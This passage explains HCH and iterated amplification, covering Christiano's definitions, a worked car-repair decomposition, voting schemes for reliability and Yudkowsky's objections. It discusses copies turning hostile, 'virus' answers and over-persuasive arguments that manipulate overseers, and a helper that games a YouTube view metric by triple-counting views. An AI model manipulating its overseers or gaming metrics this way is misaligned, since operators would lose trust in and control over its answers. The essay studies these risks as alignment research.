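# Does a tree of fallible humans converge to good answers?

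## The tree of questions, and what convergence would mean

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what the people running them intend. It describes a way to answer hard questions using only short stretches of ordinary human thinking. One person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question. She may give smaller questions to copies of herself, who each get an hour and can consult copies of their own. She then uses their answers to write her own. The process forms a tree, with the original question at the top and a person, or node, at every branching point.

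Researchers disagree about whether such a tree would give good answers. A tree of a billion people will contain many mistakes. Other nodes might catch them, or they might accumulate on the way to the top. Nobody can run the full tree, but the question matters in practice because several proposals for advanced AI involve training it to imitate the tree.

### The definition

The usual starting point is a post by Paul Christiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*, which first appeared in January 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

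As it stands the definition is circular. A finite version is easier to handle. Write H(Q) for what Hugh answers alone, and H(Q, M) for what he answers when he can put questions to M. Then:

- HCH₀(Q) = H(Q)
- HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

Hugh gives a depth-0 answer by himself. He gives a depth-1 answer with access to depth-0 answers, and a depth-2 answer with access to depth-1 answers. HCH proper is what one hopes to approach as the depth increases. Rafael Harth, commenting under the post, pointed out that this is a family of schemes, which vary by the person and the time each copy gets. He also noted that each copy's clock has to stop while it waits for answers from the copies below it.

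The tree is useful only if the questions get easier on the way down. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, the chain of Hughs never ends and no one ever works on the question. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a policy that avoids this, in which each person answers what they can, splits what they can't, and sends back "I didn't know how to make progress" when stuck.

A commenter called cousin_it asked how much a tree could work out with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thinking, with no one thinking for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with some extra machinery for passing large documents around, and said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough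 even to get fluent in calculus.

### Turning the tree into a trained model

Splitting questions into parts is attractive because it makes training data easier to collect. Machine-learning systems learn from examples or ratings, and people can supply those in bulk only for things they can do or judge quickly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model could imitate people's judgments of the designs, but those may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from how real transit systems turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. It is feasible to collect thousands of examples of a person spending a few minutes splitting a transit question into parts, but not of a person thinking about transit for a decade.

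Their method alternates two steps. In Amplification, a person answers a question with help from several copies of the current model. She picks a subquestion, the model answers it, she picks another, and after a fixed number of these she writes the final answer. In Distillation, the model trains on the resulting questions and answers until it can directly give the answers that the person and the copies reached slowly together. The cycle then repeats with copies of the improved model. At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what she manages alone. Once it has learned the easy answers, she can combine them to answer slightly harder questions. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates a very deep tree, though no one ever ran more than one level at a time. Ajeya Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares this to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose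 network learned to predict the outcome of a slow search through possible moves, which made the next search stronger.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. A model trained with it learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions, so the result is not evidence about whether people can split real ones. Whether a trained model would copy the tree faithfully is a separate question from whether the tree is worth copying.

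### One question, two levels

Suppose a family's old car has broken down. The figures below are invented.

| Node | The question it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Top (depth 2) | "The garage wants £1,400 to mend our twelve-year-old car. Mend it, or scrap it for £300 and buy a used one for £6,000? We'd keep either for three years." | "Mend it. That's about £950 cheaper, and we can live with a breakdown or two." |
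| A (depth 1) | "What does it cost to mend a twelve-year-old car for £1,400 and run it for three years, counting resale?" | "About £2,200." |
| A1 (depth 0) | "What do repairs on a twelve-year-old car come to in a year?" | "About £600." |
| A2 (depth 0) | "What does a fifteen-year-old car sell for?" | "About £1,000." |
| B (depth 1) | "What does it cost to buy a used car for £6,000 and run it for three years, counting resale?" | "About £3,450." |
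| B1 (depth 0) | "What do repairs on a £6,000 used car come to in a year?" | "About £250." |
| B2 (depth 0) | "What does a £6,000 used car sell for after three years?" | "About £3,300." |

Node A adds three years of repairs to the garage bill and subtracts the resale price. Node B does the same sum for the other car. The top node takes the £300 scrap value off B's figure, compares the two totals, and then judges how much this family minds breakdowns, which no one below could do for it. In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues similarly split the question into usefulness, cost and risk, split those again, and note that combining the answers takes value judgments at every stage.

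Now suppose the car is a model notorious for rust, and repairs actually cost £1,000 a year. Keeping it then costs £3,400 and replacing it costs £3,150, so the advice is wrong. Yet A1 gave a good answer to the question it saw, and A did its sum correctly. The mistake lies in the Decomposition, the way the top node split the question, because the top node knew which car it was and didn't say. Measuring how often the tree goes wrong therefore requires checking more than the arithmetic at each node. A deeper or better-organised tree might have caught this mistake. The top node could have asked "What should I mention when I ask about running costs?", and a copy with an hour to think would probably have answered "the model".

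In the tree as drawn, A1 can't ask which car is meant, because it gets only one message and sends only one reply. This is weak HCH. In strong HCH the copies can also hold conversations. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes copies that talk to one another directly and share an external memory. The non-profit Ought, which studied how to split up reasoning tasks, adds pointers in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A pointer is a tag that stands for a piece of data or another node, and a worker can pass it along without opening it. For example, a worker who can't read a list of a million entries in fifteen minutes can give someone else a pointer to the list, with instructions to look at the first half. Ought notes that with pointers, a large enough tree can carry out any computation, with each person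 doing one small step. Zhu warns that most people mean the weak version when they write "HCH", while Christiano had come to mean the strong one, and some arguments about what the tree can't do apply only to the weak version.

### Who sits at the nodes

William Saunders argues that picturing the nodes as workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, leaves out much of the reason anyone might have for trusting the tree. In that picture, a stranger reads a question, applies his common sense for a few minutes and replies. Saunders offers two others. In the first, a research team writes down a hundred million possible queries, with the subquestions for each and simple code to combine the answers, so the "human" at a node is only a lookup in a table. In the second, the team writes a manual on how to split questions, tests it on many people, and trains the person at the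 node to apply it. That person is then a compressed form of the table, much as a trained translator can turn any ten-word English sentence into German although no one could print a list of all such sentences. In both pictures, the case for trusting the answers rests mostly on the team's preparation and much less on the good sense of whoever is at the node.

The people in "a tree of fallible humans" need not be amateurs. A manual could tell every node to name the make of the car, which would lower the Node error rate, the chance that a node answers wrongly even though its subanswers are right. But whatever the manual's writers overlooked would be missing from every node. They would also have to foresee how reasoning can go wrong, which putting people in the tree was partly meant to avoid. Bob still has some advantage over the lookup table, since he can understand a question with a typo in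 it, where a lookup would fail.

### What "converges" can mean

"The tree converges to good answers" can mean that the answers stop changing, that they match what the person would conclude on reflection, or that they are true. People switch between these meanings, and each can hold without the others.

The top answer is stable if adding another level doesn't change it. For some questions, this can be proved. Christiano's earlier post *Implementing our considered judgment* uses the question of whether White wins a given chess position. For each legal move, Hugh asks a copy of himself whether White wins from there. The copies do the same, and a copy that reaches checkmate reports the result. Hugh needs some rule against repeating positions endlessly, or the answer for a drawn game could be anything. In general, if every line of subquestions ends within N steps at something Hugh answers unaided,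 the levels below N are never used, so HCHₙ gives the same answer for every n ≥ N.

Without that guarantee, the answers may never settle. Suppose Hugh is a contrarian who answers yes when alone, and otherwise asks a copy of himself the same question and gives the opposite answer. His answer is yes at depth 0, no at depth 1, yes at depth 2, and so on. Christiano's earlier post gets stability in a different way. Let J be any function that answers questions, and let R[J] be the answers Hugh gives after a few days in which he can call on J as often as he likes. If J = R[J], further reflection changes nothing, and Christiano calls J Hugh's considered judgment. At least one such J always exists, provided J may answer at random. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable bounded space to itself maps at least one point to itself. For the contrarian,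 this J answers yes half the time, but adding levels to his tree never produces it.

There may also be too many fixed points. If Hugh repeats whatever J tells him, every J satisfies the equation, including the absurd ones. When cousin_it raised this about HCH, Christiano agreed that there can be a whole class of solutions when the questions are circular. He said he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

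Christiano uses "considered judgment" in a technical sense. Ordinarily, a person's considered judgment is what they would conclude after as much thought and help as they wanted, and a stable J can fall well short of that. His example is a four-year-old asked about political economy. However often she consults her considered judgment, her answer will probably be no better than her first reaction, because she doesn't know what to ask, but it would still be stable. Christiano thinks adults are different because they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the reply. Much of the case for the tree depends on whether he is right. Zhu's description of HCH as trying to capture what a person would think given arbitrarily long is also a hope, because nothing in the definition makes a billion copies with an hour each and no shared memory of the work equivalent to one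 person who has spent a century on a problem.

Even if the tree reaches the answer we would reach on reflection, that answer may not be true. For example, the tree can't work out exactly how much Mars weighs unless Hugh has the relevant measurements or can get them in the time allowed, because more copies of him add thinking but no data. Christiano doubts that this matters much in practice, because the tree can recommend an experiment when someone asks it what to do next. That works for Mars, but no one knows what experiment would show whether it is wrong to eat animals. Some philosophers would deny that there is any truth on that question beyond what people would conclude on reflection. On their view, a tree that matched our considered judgment could not be wrong, while their opponents would say it still could be.

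### Wrong answers and hostile ones

Besides ordinary mistakes, such as a node putting repairs at £600 when they cost £1,000, Christiano worries about answers that impair the judgment of the person reading them. His extreme case is a "virus", an answer that makes its reader give the same answer to any question they are working on. If every J(Q) is the virus then J = R[J], so this is also a stable state. He thinks such a pure form is unlikely, if only because Hugh can answer some questions without asking anyone. A milder version seems more likely. If Hugh has his copies search through every possible argument for the best one, the winner may be extremely persuasive without being accurate, because the search selects for arguments that convince the person checking them.

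Zhu describes a different remedy for each of the two kinds of failure. Reliability amplification combines copies that are right, say, 80 per cent of the time into a group that is right far more often. Security amplification shrinks the set of inputs that make the group, in Zhu's words, "go insane". A tree can also do harm even if none of its answers is hostile. Zhu imagines an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of helpers proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times.

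The tree's safety is a separate question from its capability. Cotra lists a condition for each. Amplification must not introduce aims that the person doesn't share, and at least some people must be able to use helpers to extend their abilities without limit. A tree of people who reply "I don't know" to everything meets the safety condition but is useless, while one that can derive general relativity could still talk its operator into something terrible. Zhu says outright that Christiano's programme aims to build a capable assistant that stays under its operators' control and tries to help, not one that makes centuries of philosophical progress. Safety and capability also conflict inside the tree. Christiano observed that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. For example, a Hugh who refuses to read any argument he can't check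 line by line will be very hard to fool but will miss a good deal.

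## The case that fallible people get there in the end

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of Christiano's programme, and Christiano replied point by point. One of Yudkowsky's worries was that a tree can't get smarter than the thinking inside it allows. He imagined a neural network that finds better Go moves the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Training a second network to start where the first one stopped wouldn't get past that limit, because the networks get no outside feedback on whether their moves are winning. A tree of people also has only its own opinions to go on. Yudkowsky therefore argued that Amplification works only if the person in the tree could become very smart given unlimited time.

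Christiano agreed that Amplification does no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he thought that people "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face", even if each person has only a short time to think.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, and "good enough" is a weaker standard than truth, but a tree that quickly settled on a foolish answer still wouldn't satisfy the claim. The boldest part of the claim is that people can reach good enough answers when each has only a short time. Many would grant that a sensible person with ten thousand years could sort out most of what puzzles her. In the tree no one gets more than an hour or a day, so extra copies have to make up for the lack of time. Christiano didn't defend this in the reply, but much of his writing from 2016 to 2019 bears on it. He argues there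 that past some level of competence more thinking keeps helping, and that a group might remove failures faster than it adds them.

### Knowing how to look for what you lack

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) illustrates a single step with a small example. Someone asks the system whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and it replies that it doesn't know. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). Because she knew what to ask, she can answer that sugar is about six times more soluble, an answer neither she nor the system had at the start.

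If people repeat such steps, the answers may keep improving or may hit a ceiling, which Christiano calls an obstruction. An obstruction divides all possible question-answerers into a lower group and an upper group, such that Amplification never turns a member of the lower group into something at least as good as a member of the upper one. For example, Hugh's brain might contain a random rule that turns any string of ones and zeros into a yes or no. He can't explain the rule, and he can apply it only by hearing the whole string, one digit per second. If each copy of Hugh has an hour, no tree of Hughs can apply the rule to a string that takes two hours to read out.

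The optimistic view is that ordinary adults have no fixed limit that matters much, even if they start out ignorant and slow. On this view, they have passed a threshold that the four-year-old asked about political economy has not reached. Someone past it can notice that she is stuck, look for a better method, check that it is better, and then use it, including to find the next one.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers how little ability a person could start with. To protect the people in the tree from manipulation, he proposes letting them see only small, simple questions, perhaps the billion most common ones. They would then lose every skill that people can use but can't explain. A translator who never sees a whole French sentence will translate it worse, and after enough rounds the people in the tree may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting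 a dictionary. He thinks this might be acceptable, because a group that knows to look for a dictionary can relearn French from the outside world. He leaves open whether enough copies of such an "impoverished overseer" could form arbitrarily smart groups or would stop improving at some point.

If a tree of fallible humans could converge to good answers, a giant table of human answers to small questions would be enough to produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. Christiano calls this set of questions a core. If humans can reason without limit, some core must exist, because the set of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. Finding a small core is much harder. If Amplification works well, he thinks there is about an even chance that it uses a core researchers understand rather than a messy one learned from people. He expects the core to contain something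 closer to a solution to metaphilosophy, which would automate how people answer questions such as which theory of rational choice is correct, than the answers themselves.

Christiano also gives a case in which the tree might fail. People who have never learned calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each has only a day. Normally at least one author would have to understand relativity, but a day may be too short to learn it. If so, the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must still write correct sentences. "This sounds like a hard problem," he wrote. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives a smaller version, in which someone has fifteen minutes to solve a maths textbook problem by delegating to people who don't know the material and have fifteen minutes each with the book.

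### What a universal reasoner would have to do

Christiano calls a reasoner above the threshold "universal", by analogy with a universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can run, with only a modest slowdown. A large enough tree with pointers is easily universal in this sense, but the people in it could be running a program that none of them understands, with no reason to believe its output, so Christiano needs a stricter sense of the word.

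He attempts one in *Towards formalizing universality*, which he had published by January 2019. Take a question-answerer A, such as the tree, and some other computation C, such as a chess program or a trained neural network. One can often read beliefs off what C does. For instance, a chess program may play as if a pawn were worth three moves. A should be better informed than C on every reasonable reading of C's beliefs. To make this precise, Christiano brings in an observer with expectations 𝔼, and writes 𝔼¹ for the expectations of A and 𝔼² for those of C. A dominates C in the observer's eyes if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

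𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

A dominates C if the observer keeps trusting A whatever she learns about what A and C believe. If A puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent and C puts it at 80, she hears both estimates and still says 30. A is universal if it dominates every C when it has somewhat more resources than C. Christiano says the definition is preliminary and depends on the observer, since A must know any fact she knows. Even if A dominates C, C could still fool A, but the observer has no reason to expect it.

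Christiano considers several kinds of C and how the tree might keep up with each. In one, C searches for a program that answers a set of old questions correctly, and finds one that reasons from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If the tree can see the same questions, it can see that the axioms predict the answers, conclude that they are probably true, and make the same deductions as C. In another, one part of C designs a new method of reasoning and has good grounds to think it will work. A tree that understands those grounds can adopt the method too, then look for further improvements from a better starting point. This second case comes closest to the idea that a competent reasoner can keep finding better methods, and Christiano was "tentatively optimistic" about it.

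Christiano was much more worried about methods that work with no explanation of why. His example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers to maximise a mathematical quantity, then reading the forecast off one corner of the table. A track record can show that the forecasts are good, but the tree would also have to find out what the other numbers mean and whether to believe them. Christiano calls his account of how it might do that speculative. He also doubts that people who read whatever reaches them would be universal, since complicated inputs are likely to make them behave badly. He would restrict what each person sees, while leaving enough for the group to reason about anything.

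Christiano has a definition and some encouraging cases, but no proof that a tree of people meets the definition. The cases also depend heavily on track records. The tree comes to trust an axiom because the axiom predicts answers that someone already has, but no one has a list of settled moral questions to test moral axioms against.

### Three copies and a vote

Even if people can keep finding better methods, a tree that uses them takes many steps, and any step may go wrong. Suppose an answer combines ten others, each bad 1 per cent of the time, and one bad part spoils the whole. Then the combined answer is bad almost 10 per cent of the time. If the failure rate starts at one in a million and grows roughly tenfold with each level, it reaches about 63 per cent after six levels.

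Reliability amplification, which Christiano proposed in October 2016, is meant to prevent this. He treats an unreliable agent as a lottery. With probability 1 − ε you draw a copy that means well, and with probability ε you draw an adversary. The group draws three copies and takes these steps:

1. The three talk the problem over for a while.
2. Each proposes an action.
3. Each marks every proposal it approves of, which may be more than one.
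4. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

With ε at 1 per cent and independent draws, the possibilities are:

| Bad copies among the three | How often | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | An acceptable action wins |
| One | 2.94% | Depends on whether the two good copies spot the bad proposal |
| Two or three | 0.03% | A bad action probably wins |

Christiano ignores the cases with two or more bad copies, which are too rare to matter when ε is small. When ε is 1 per cent, the case with one bad copy is about a hundred times as common. If the two good copies can't tell the proposals apart, the group in effect picks one of the three at random. It then chooses the bad one a third of the time, and a third of roughly 3ε is ε, the same failure rate as a single copy. If the good copies always spot the bad proposal, the group can fail only when two or more copies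 are bad, and the failure rate drops from ε to about 3ε², or from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. Christiano writes this best case as O(ε²), meaning at most some constant times ε².

Between these extremes, a small advantage still helps. If the good copies let the bad proposal through one time in ten, the failure rate drops from 1 per cent to about 0.32 per cent. Combining three of these trios into a group, and then three of those groups into a larger one, brings the rate down to about 0.03 per cent with 27 copies. Perfect judges would reach that rate with three. This assumes that the good copies stay as good at spotting bad proposals in every round.

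A series of decisions is harder. Imagine three people planning a textbook, who each want a different chapter order. If the group adopts one person's first chapter, it depends on her to know where the book is going. If she goes bad in chapter four, the others can't carry on her plan. Christiano answers that the group has to build a shared plan that any of them could continue. He put the voting scheme into his code for an early version of the programme, and moved the problem from the list headed "FIXME: will fail" to the one headed "TODO: needs improvement".

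### What the vote takes for granted

Engineers have long made computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. Christiano stresses that his problem is harder and has no solution without further assumptions.

Good copies must recognise good proposals more often than chance, and they must also be able to agree. In a calculation, all the machines that work correctly give the same number, but many questions have a range of acceptable answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random among the hundred. Three copies will usually give three different answers. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, the bad answer looks like any other answer with a single supporter, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent however many copies there are.

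The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A malicious superintelligence voting with two friendly people will probably get more of its way than one vote in three should give it. Even if the others reject its own proposal, it can swing the choice between their proposals towards the one with a flaw they haven't noticed. The probability that at least one of the three copies is bad is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single copy, so if a bad copy is much cleverer than the others, voting can be worse than relying on a single copy.

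Finally, arguing takes time away from people's own work. Triple calculation takes three times as much work, but each machine still finishes its own sum. A person with an hour who spends twenty minutes criticising other people's proposals has only forty minutes left for her own. Christiano wasn't sure that the scheme could make up for this.

### Buying reliability with capability

Because of that lost time, a step that makes the group more reliable also makes it somewhat less capable. An amplification step does the reverse. Christiano hopes that alternating the two will make the group both more reliable and more capable overall.

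In the best case this works whenever ε starts small enough. Suppose that making up the capability lost in one vote takes two Amplification steps, and that each step multiplies the failure rate by ten. The vote and the two steps together change the rate from ε to 300ε². A rate of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent rises to 3 per cent. Repeating the cycle makes the group more reliable each time if the initial rate is below one failure in 300, and less reliable if it is above that.

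Christiano thinks it more likely that a vote only divides the failure rate by some constant. He describes the exchange with four quantities:

- R is the factor by which a reliability step divides the failure rate.
- Δ is the capability that a reliability step costs.
- R′ is the factor by which an Amplification step multiplies the failure rate.
- Δ′ is the capability that an Amplification step adds.

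Some mix of steps improves both reliability and capability if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. The condition uses logarithms because failure rates multiply from step to step, while capability, in this model, adds up. Suppose an Amplification step adds 3 units of capability and multiplies failures by 10, and a reliability step removes 1 unit of capability and divides failures by 3. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3 and the right side is about 2.1, so the condition holds. Two Amplification steps and five reliability steps then leave the group one unit more capable, with failures down by a factor of about 2.4.

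If a reliability step only halves the failure rate, the right side rises to about 3.3 and no mix of steps works. In the three-way vote, this happens when good copies let a bad proposal through one time in six instead of one time in nine. Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Capability has no natural unit, so no one can look up Δ and Δ′. The condition also has to keep holding as the questions get harder. If bad proposals become harder to spot at higher levels, R shrinks, and progress may stop at the level where the two sides become equal. The reliability of the original human and the training method also sets a lower limit on ε.

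### Hostile copies and mistaken ones

Christiano's ε measures how often a copy turns against the people it works for, not how often it makes ordinary mistakes. In his example, he might feel an irresistible urge "to watch the world burn" one day in a million, and a group should reduce this to one day in a billion. He distinguishes this kind of failure from incompetence. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined alignment as an AI trying to do what you want it to do, and a system can try and still get things wrong. He told Yudkowsky that his imperfect imitations of people would "mess up all over the place", and that he aimed to keep this from making them hostile.

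Suppose ε is instead the Node error rate, which counts honest mistakes. A person who has made an honest mistake isn't trying to win the vote, so she may give way when a colleague points it out. One copy who is right can even persuade two who are wrong, if she can show them the mistake. Many honest mistakes also do no damage further up the tree. If the person estimating repairs on the family's old car had said £700 a year instead of £600, repairing it would still have been the cheaper choice.

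But honest mistakes are far more common than one in a million, and squaring a large error rate reduces it proportionally less. If each copy is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If a copy that is right can always convince the other two, the group is wrong only when all three are, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. So the result depends heavily on whether someone who is right can show it. She usually can if the mistake is in arithmetic, but if the claim is about whether future people count morally as much as present ones, the others may understand her argument and still disagree.

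Independence is also harder to defend for mistakes than for a rare murderous impulse. If copies of one person all make the same mistake, they will vote for the same wrong answer. A reader commented similarly on Christiano's proposal that voting makes failure even more likely on questions where a copy is already very likely to fail. Christiano left it to security amplification to handle failures caused by particular inputs.

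### How sure Christiano was

Christiano presented all this as a conditional hope. He ended the 2016 proposal by saying that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures "could well be a fatal problem" for attempts to build a powerful, well-meaning agent out of weaker ones. In *Universality and security amplification* he was more confident, calling reliability amplification "probably possible" because a large group of copies who hardly ever go bad will very rarely contain two bad ones at once. That argument covers random hostility but not honest mistakes. In *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his whole approach was doomed, and said it wasn't clear whether its many possible problems could be resolved.

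Christiano returned to the subject in a later comment under the 2018 exchange, after a critic accused him of claiming to have removed the pressures that turn a well-meaning group against its purpose. He replied that he had described removing them as a goal. He listed three that still worried him: deliberate competitive optimising by people in the group, the spread of ideas that are good at spreading, and hostile reasoning that occasionally arises in one person. He said he was struggling with these but believed there were plausible ways to deal with them, which the critic called hand-waving.

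## The case that small pieces of thought do not add up

Christiano's case depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small tasks for workers who each see little of the whole. If they can't, voting among copies won't help, because none of the copies will have the thought the question needs. Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that some ideas take longer to understand than anyone in the tree has. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that companies already try to split up thinking and are bad at it.

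### Inventing what no one has time to learn

Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies of someone clever who has never studied much maths. Each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic, could understand algebra by the evening, and then stops. Yudkowsky asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives (the Hessian).

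Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because he wanted an idea that is hard to explain to a general audience, though he admitted that nobody used the method any more. Someone who has never learned calculus can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but he saw no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for that person to design anything with it. If a good comparison did exist, someone who understood calculus would probably have to come up with it.

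The tree might produce the method in two ways. Someone in it might come to understand the method, but learning it would take her more than a day, even with notes from colleagues. Or the people might carry out the small steps of a program that works out the method, without any of them understanding it. A big enough tree with pointers could do this, but the people would contribute only labour. Yudkowsky compared each of them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

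Yudkowsky's objection to the second way is that the people can't judge what they are producing. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for shuffling symbols. This man, Yudkowsky pointed out, can't use the room to order the dish he would like. In the same way, good people who operate a machine don't make the machine good. Letting them depart from the rules when they disapprove of something doesn't help, because they don't know what the symbols are for. Christiano had once described to him people who live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with none of them understanding the whole, and Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

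One way out is to judge the method by its results, since a person who knows no calculus can still see that a network trained in the new way makes fewer errors. But another of Yudkowsky's examples, about trained systems in general, shows how little this test covers. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory chips send out mobile-phone signals.

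In his Go example, which concerns the limit on what the group can reach, running a network for longer improves it only so far. AlphaGo avoids this limit because its search is an algorithm that researchers understand, and the search measures moves against an outside standard, which is who wins. Christiano later agreed that AlphaGo Zero needed a method that would play perfectly given unlimited computation. He also agreed that any safe way of amplifying people could probably be used to build a safe AI directly, though this would take enormous resources.

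Yudkowsky's doubts were partly about how little time and ability each person would have. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things". But Christiano couldn't collect enough training examples if each person worked for a month. Yudkowsky also understood that the practical version would start with agents less intelligent than the average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and a day to live would ever invent the wheel, however many of them there were.

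### What Christiano's reply leaves open

Christiano accepted that well-meaning people can together carry out a plan that none of them would want, but he thought this happens only when some process searches hard for the wrong thing. He therefore hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. This reply addresses whether the tree is safe but leaves open what it can invent.

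He proposed an experiment on whether the people in the tree could invent anything. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be broken into parts, and that they should look for simple, concrete tasks on which they expected different results. He wouldn't use inventing Hessian-free optimization as the task, because inventing algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. He thought other feasible tasks looked even harder, but first wanted to know what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

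The offer was reasonable, but it didn't explain how the people in the example would succeed. Zhu tried to explain a similar case, in which people who don't know calculus have to work out how to build a rocket. He thought they would struggle in weak HCH, but that in strong HCH the knowledge could build up in the shared memory while the people acted as workers for a larger thinking system, "much like ants in an ant colony". He added that he was still somewhat confused about the details. His solution is the situation Yudkowsky warned about, because ants don't understand what their colony is doing.

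Zhu also argued that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. He estimated that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem after two billion years of reflection. Even if that's right, the estimate is for a person who can spend ten years getting used to a new subject before using it, so it doesn't show that the same two billion years would be enough if split into separate days.

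Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. Nobody in the exchange explained how people with a day each would come to understand an idea that takes longer than a day to learn. But Yudkowsky didn't show that many of the questions people need answered depend on such ideas, or that someone must understand a whole idea to judge it. A person can check one step of a proof without following the rest. How much of an idea people can check this way may depend on the idea.

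### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The people in the tree also have to put their thoughts into words, and Yudkowsky doubted that words can convey enough of their thinking. In a later discussion of Zhu's account, he argued that much of what makes people intelligent happens below the level of speech, and that someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't get better by playing it lacks an important part of intelligence.

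*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses this doubt to test Christiano's claim that the tree could be universal. A universal tree should be better informed than an AI theorem-prover that thinks as Srinivasa Ramanujan did, the Indian mathematician famous for results he seemed to reach by intuition. In one story, a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. He had to find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "then the answer came to my mind".

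Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them correct. The post therefore grants that step-by-step reasoning can verify his work, but it questions whether such reasoning could have produced it, since it identifies no later mathematician who thought in the same style. If a tree of humans can only check ideas, someone else has to supply them.

One reply to the Ramanujan question argues that the flashes are exaggerated, and that the street puzzle in particular has an ordinary solution. Call the house x. The steps are:

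1. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2.
2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.
3. This is a case of Pell's equation, a² − 2b² = 1, with a = 2n + 1 and b = 2x.
4. In any solution with large numbers, a/b is very close to √2, so the solutions appear among the fractions one gets by cutting off the continued fraction for √2, which are 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on.
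5. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The last one listed gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the required range.

A node could do any one of these steps in an hour. By the reply's estimate, an experienced mathematician would see the link to Pell's equation within a minute, and then think of continued fractions almost instantly, because textbooks always treat the two together. The reply also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's pre-Cambridge notebooks and was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Even the famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways was already in a notebook.

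This makes Ramanujan much less mysterious, but it only partly helps the tree. According to the same reply, people come to see such connections quickly after hundreds or thousands of hours in one area of maths. A copy who stops after a day never gets those hours. If Hugh was a number theorist before he entered the tree, all his copies will recognise Pell's equation. Otherwise, someone has to think of looking in a book, and some copy has to find the equation there. That may work for a named equation, but not for a new area of maths, which has no books yet.

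Another commenter thought the tree could plausibly match the theorem-prover by finding out why it works and then reasoning the same way, but that this might be very slow. Christiano assumes that if a computation takes N steps, a tree given kN steps can dominate it, for some modest constant k. Understanding a confusing program could take far more than a fixed multiple of the steps needed to run it, and might first require new theory, such as a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The commenter suggested a weaker rule for some purposes, in which the tree treats as suspect any computation it can't understand within kN steps. This rule would protect the tree from a prover it couldn't understand, but the tree would also have to do without that prover's theorems.

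### What companies suggest

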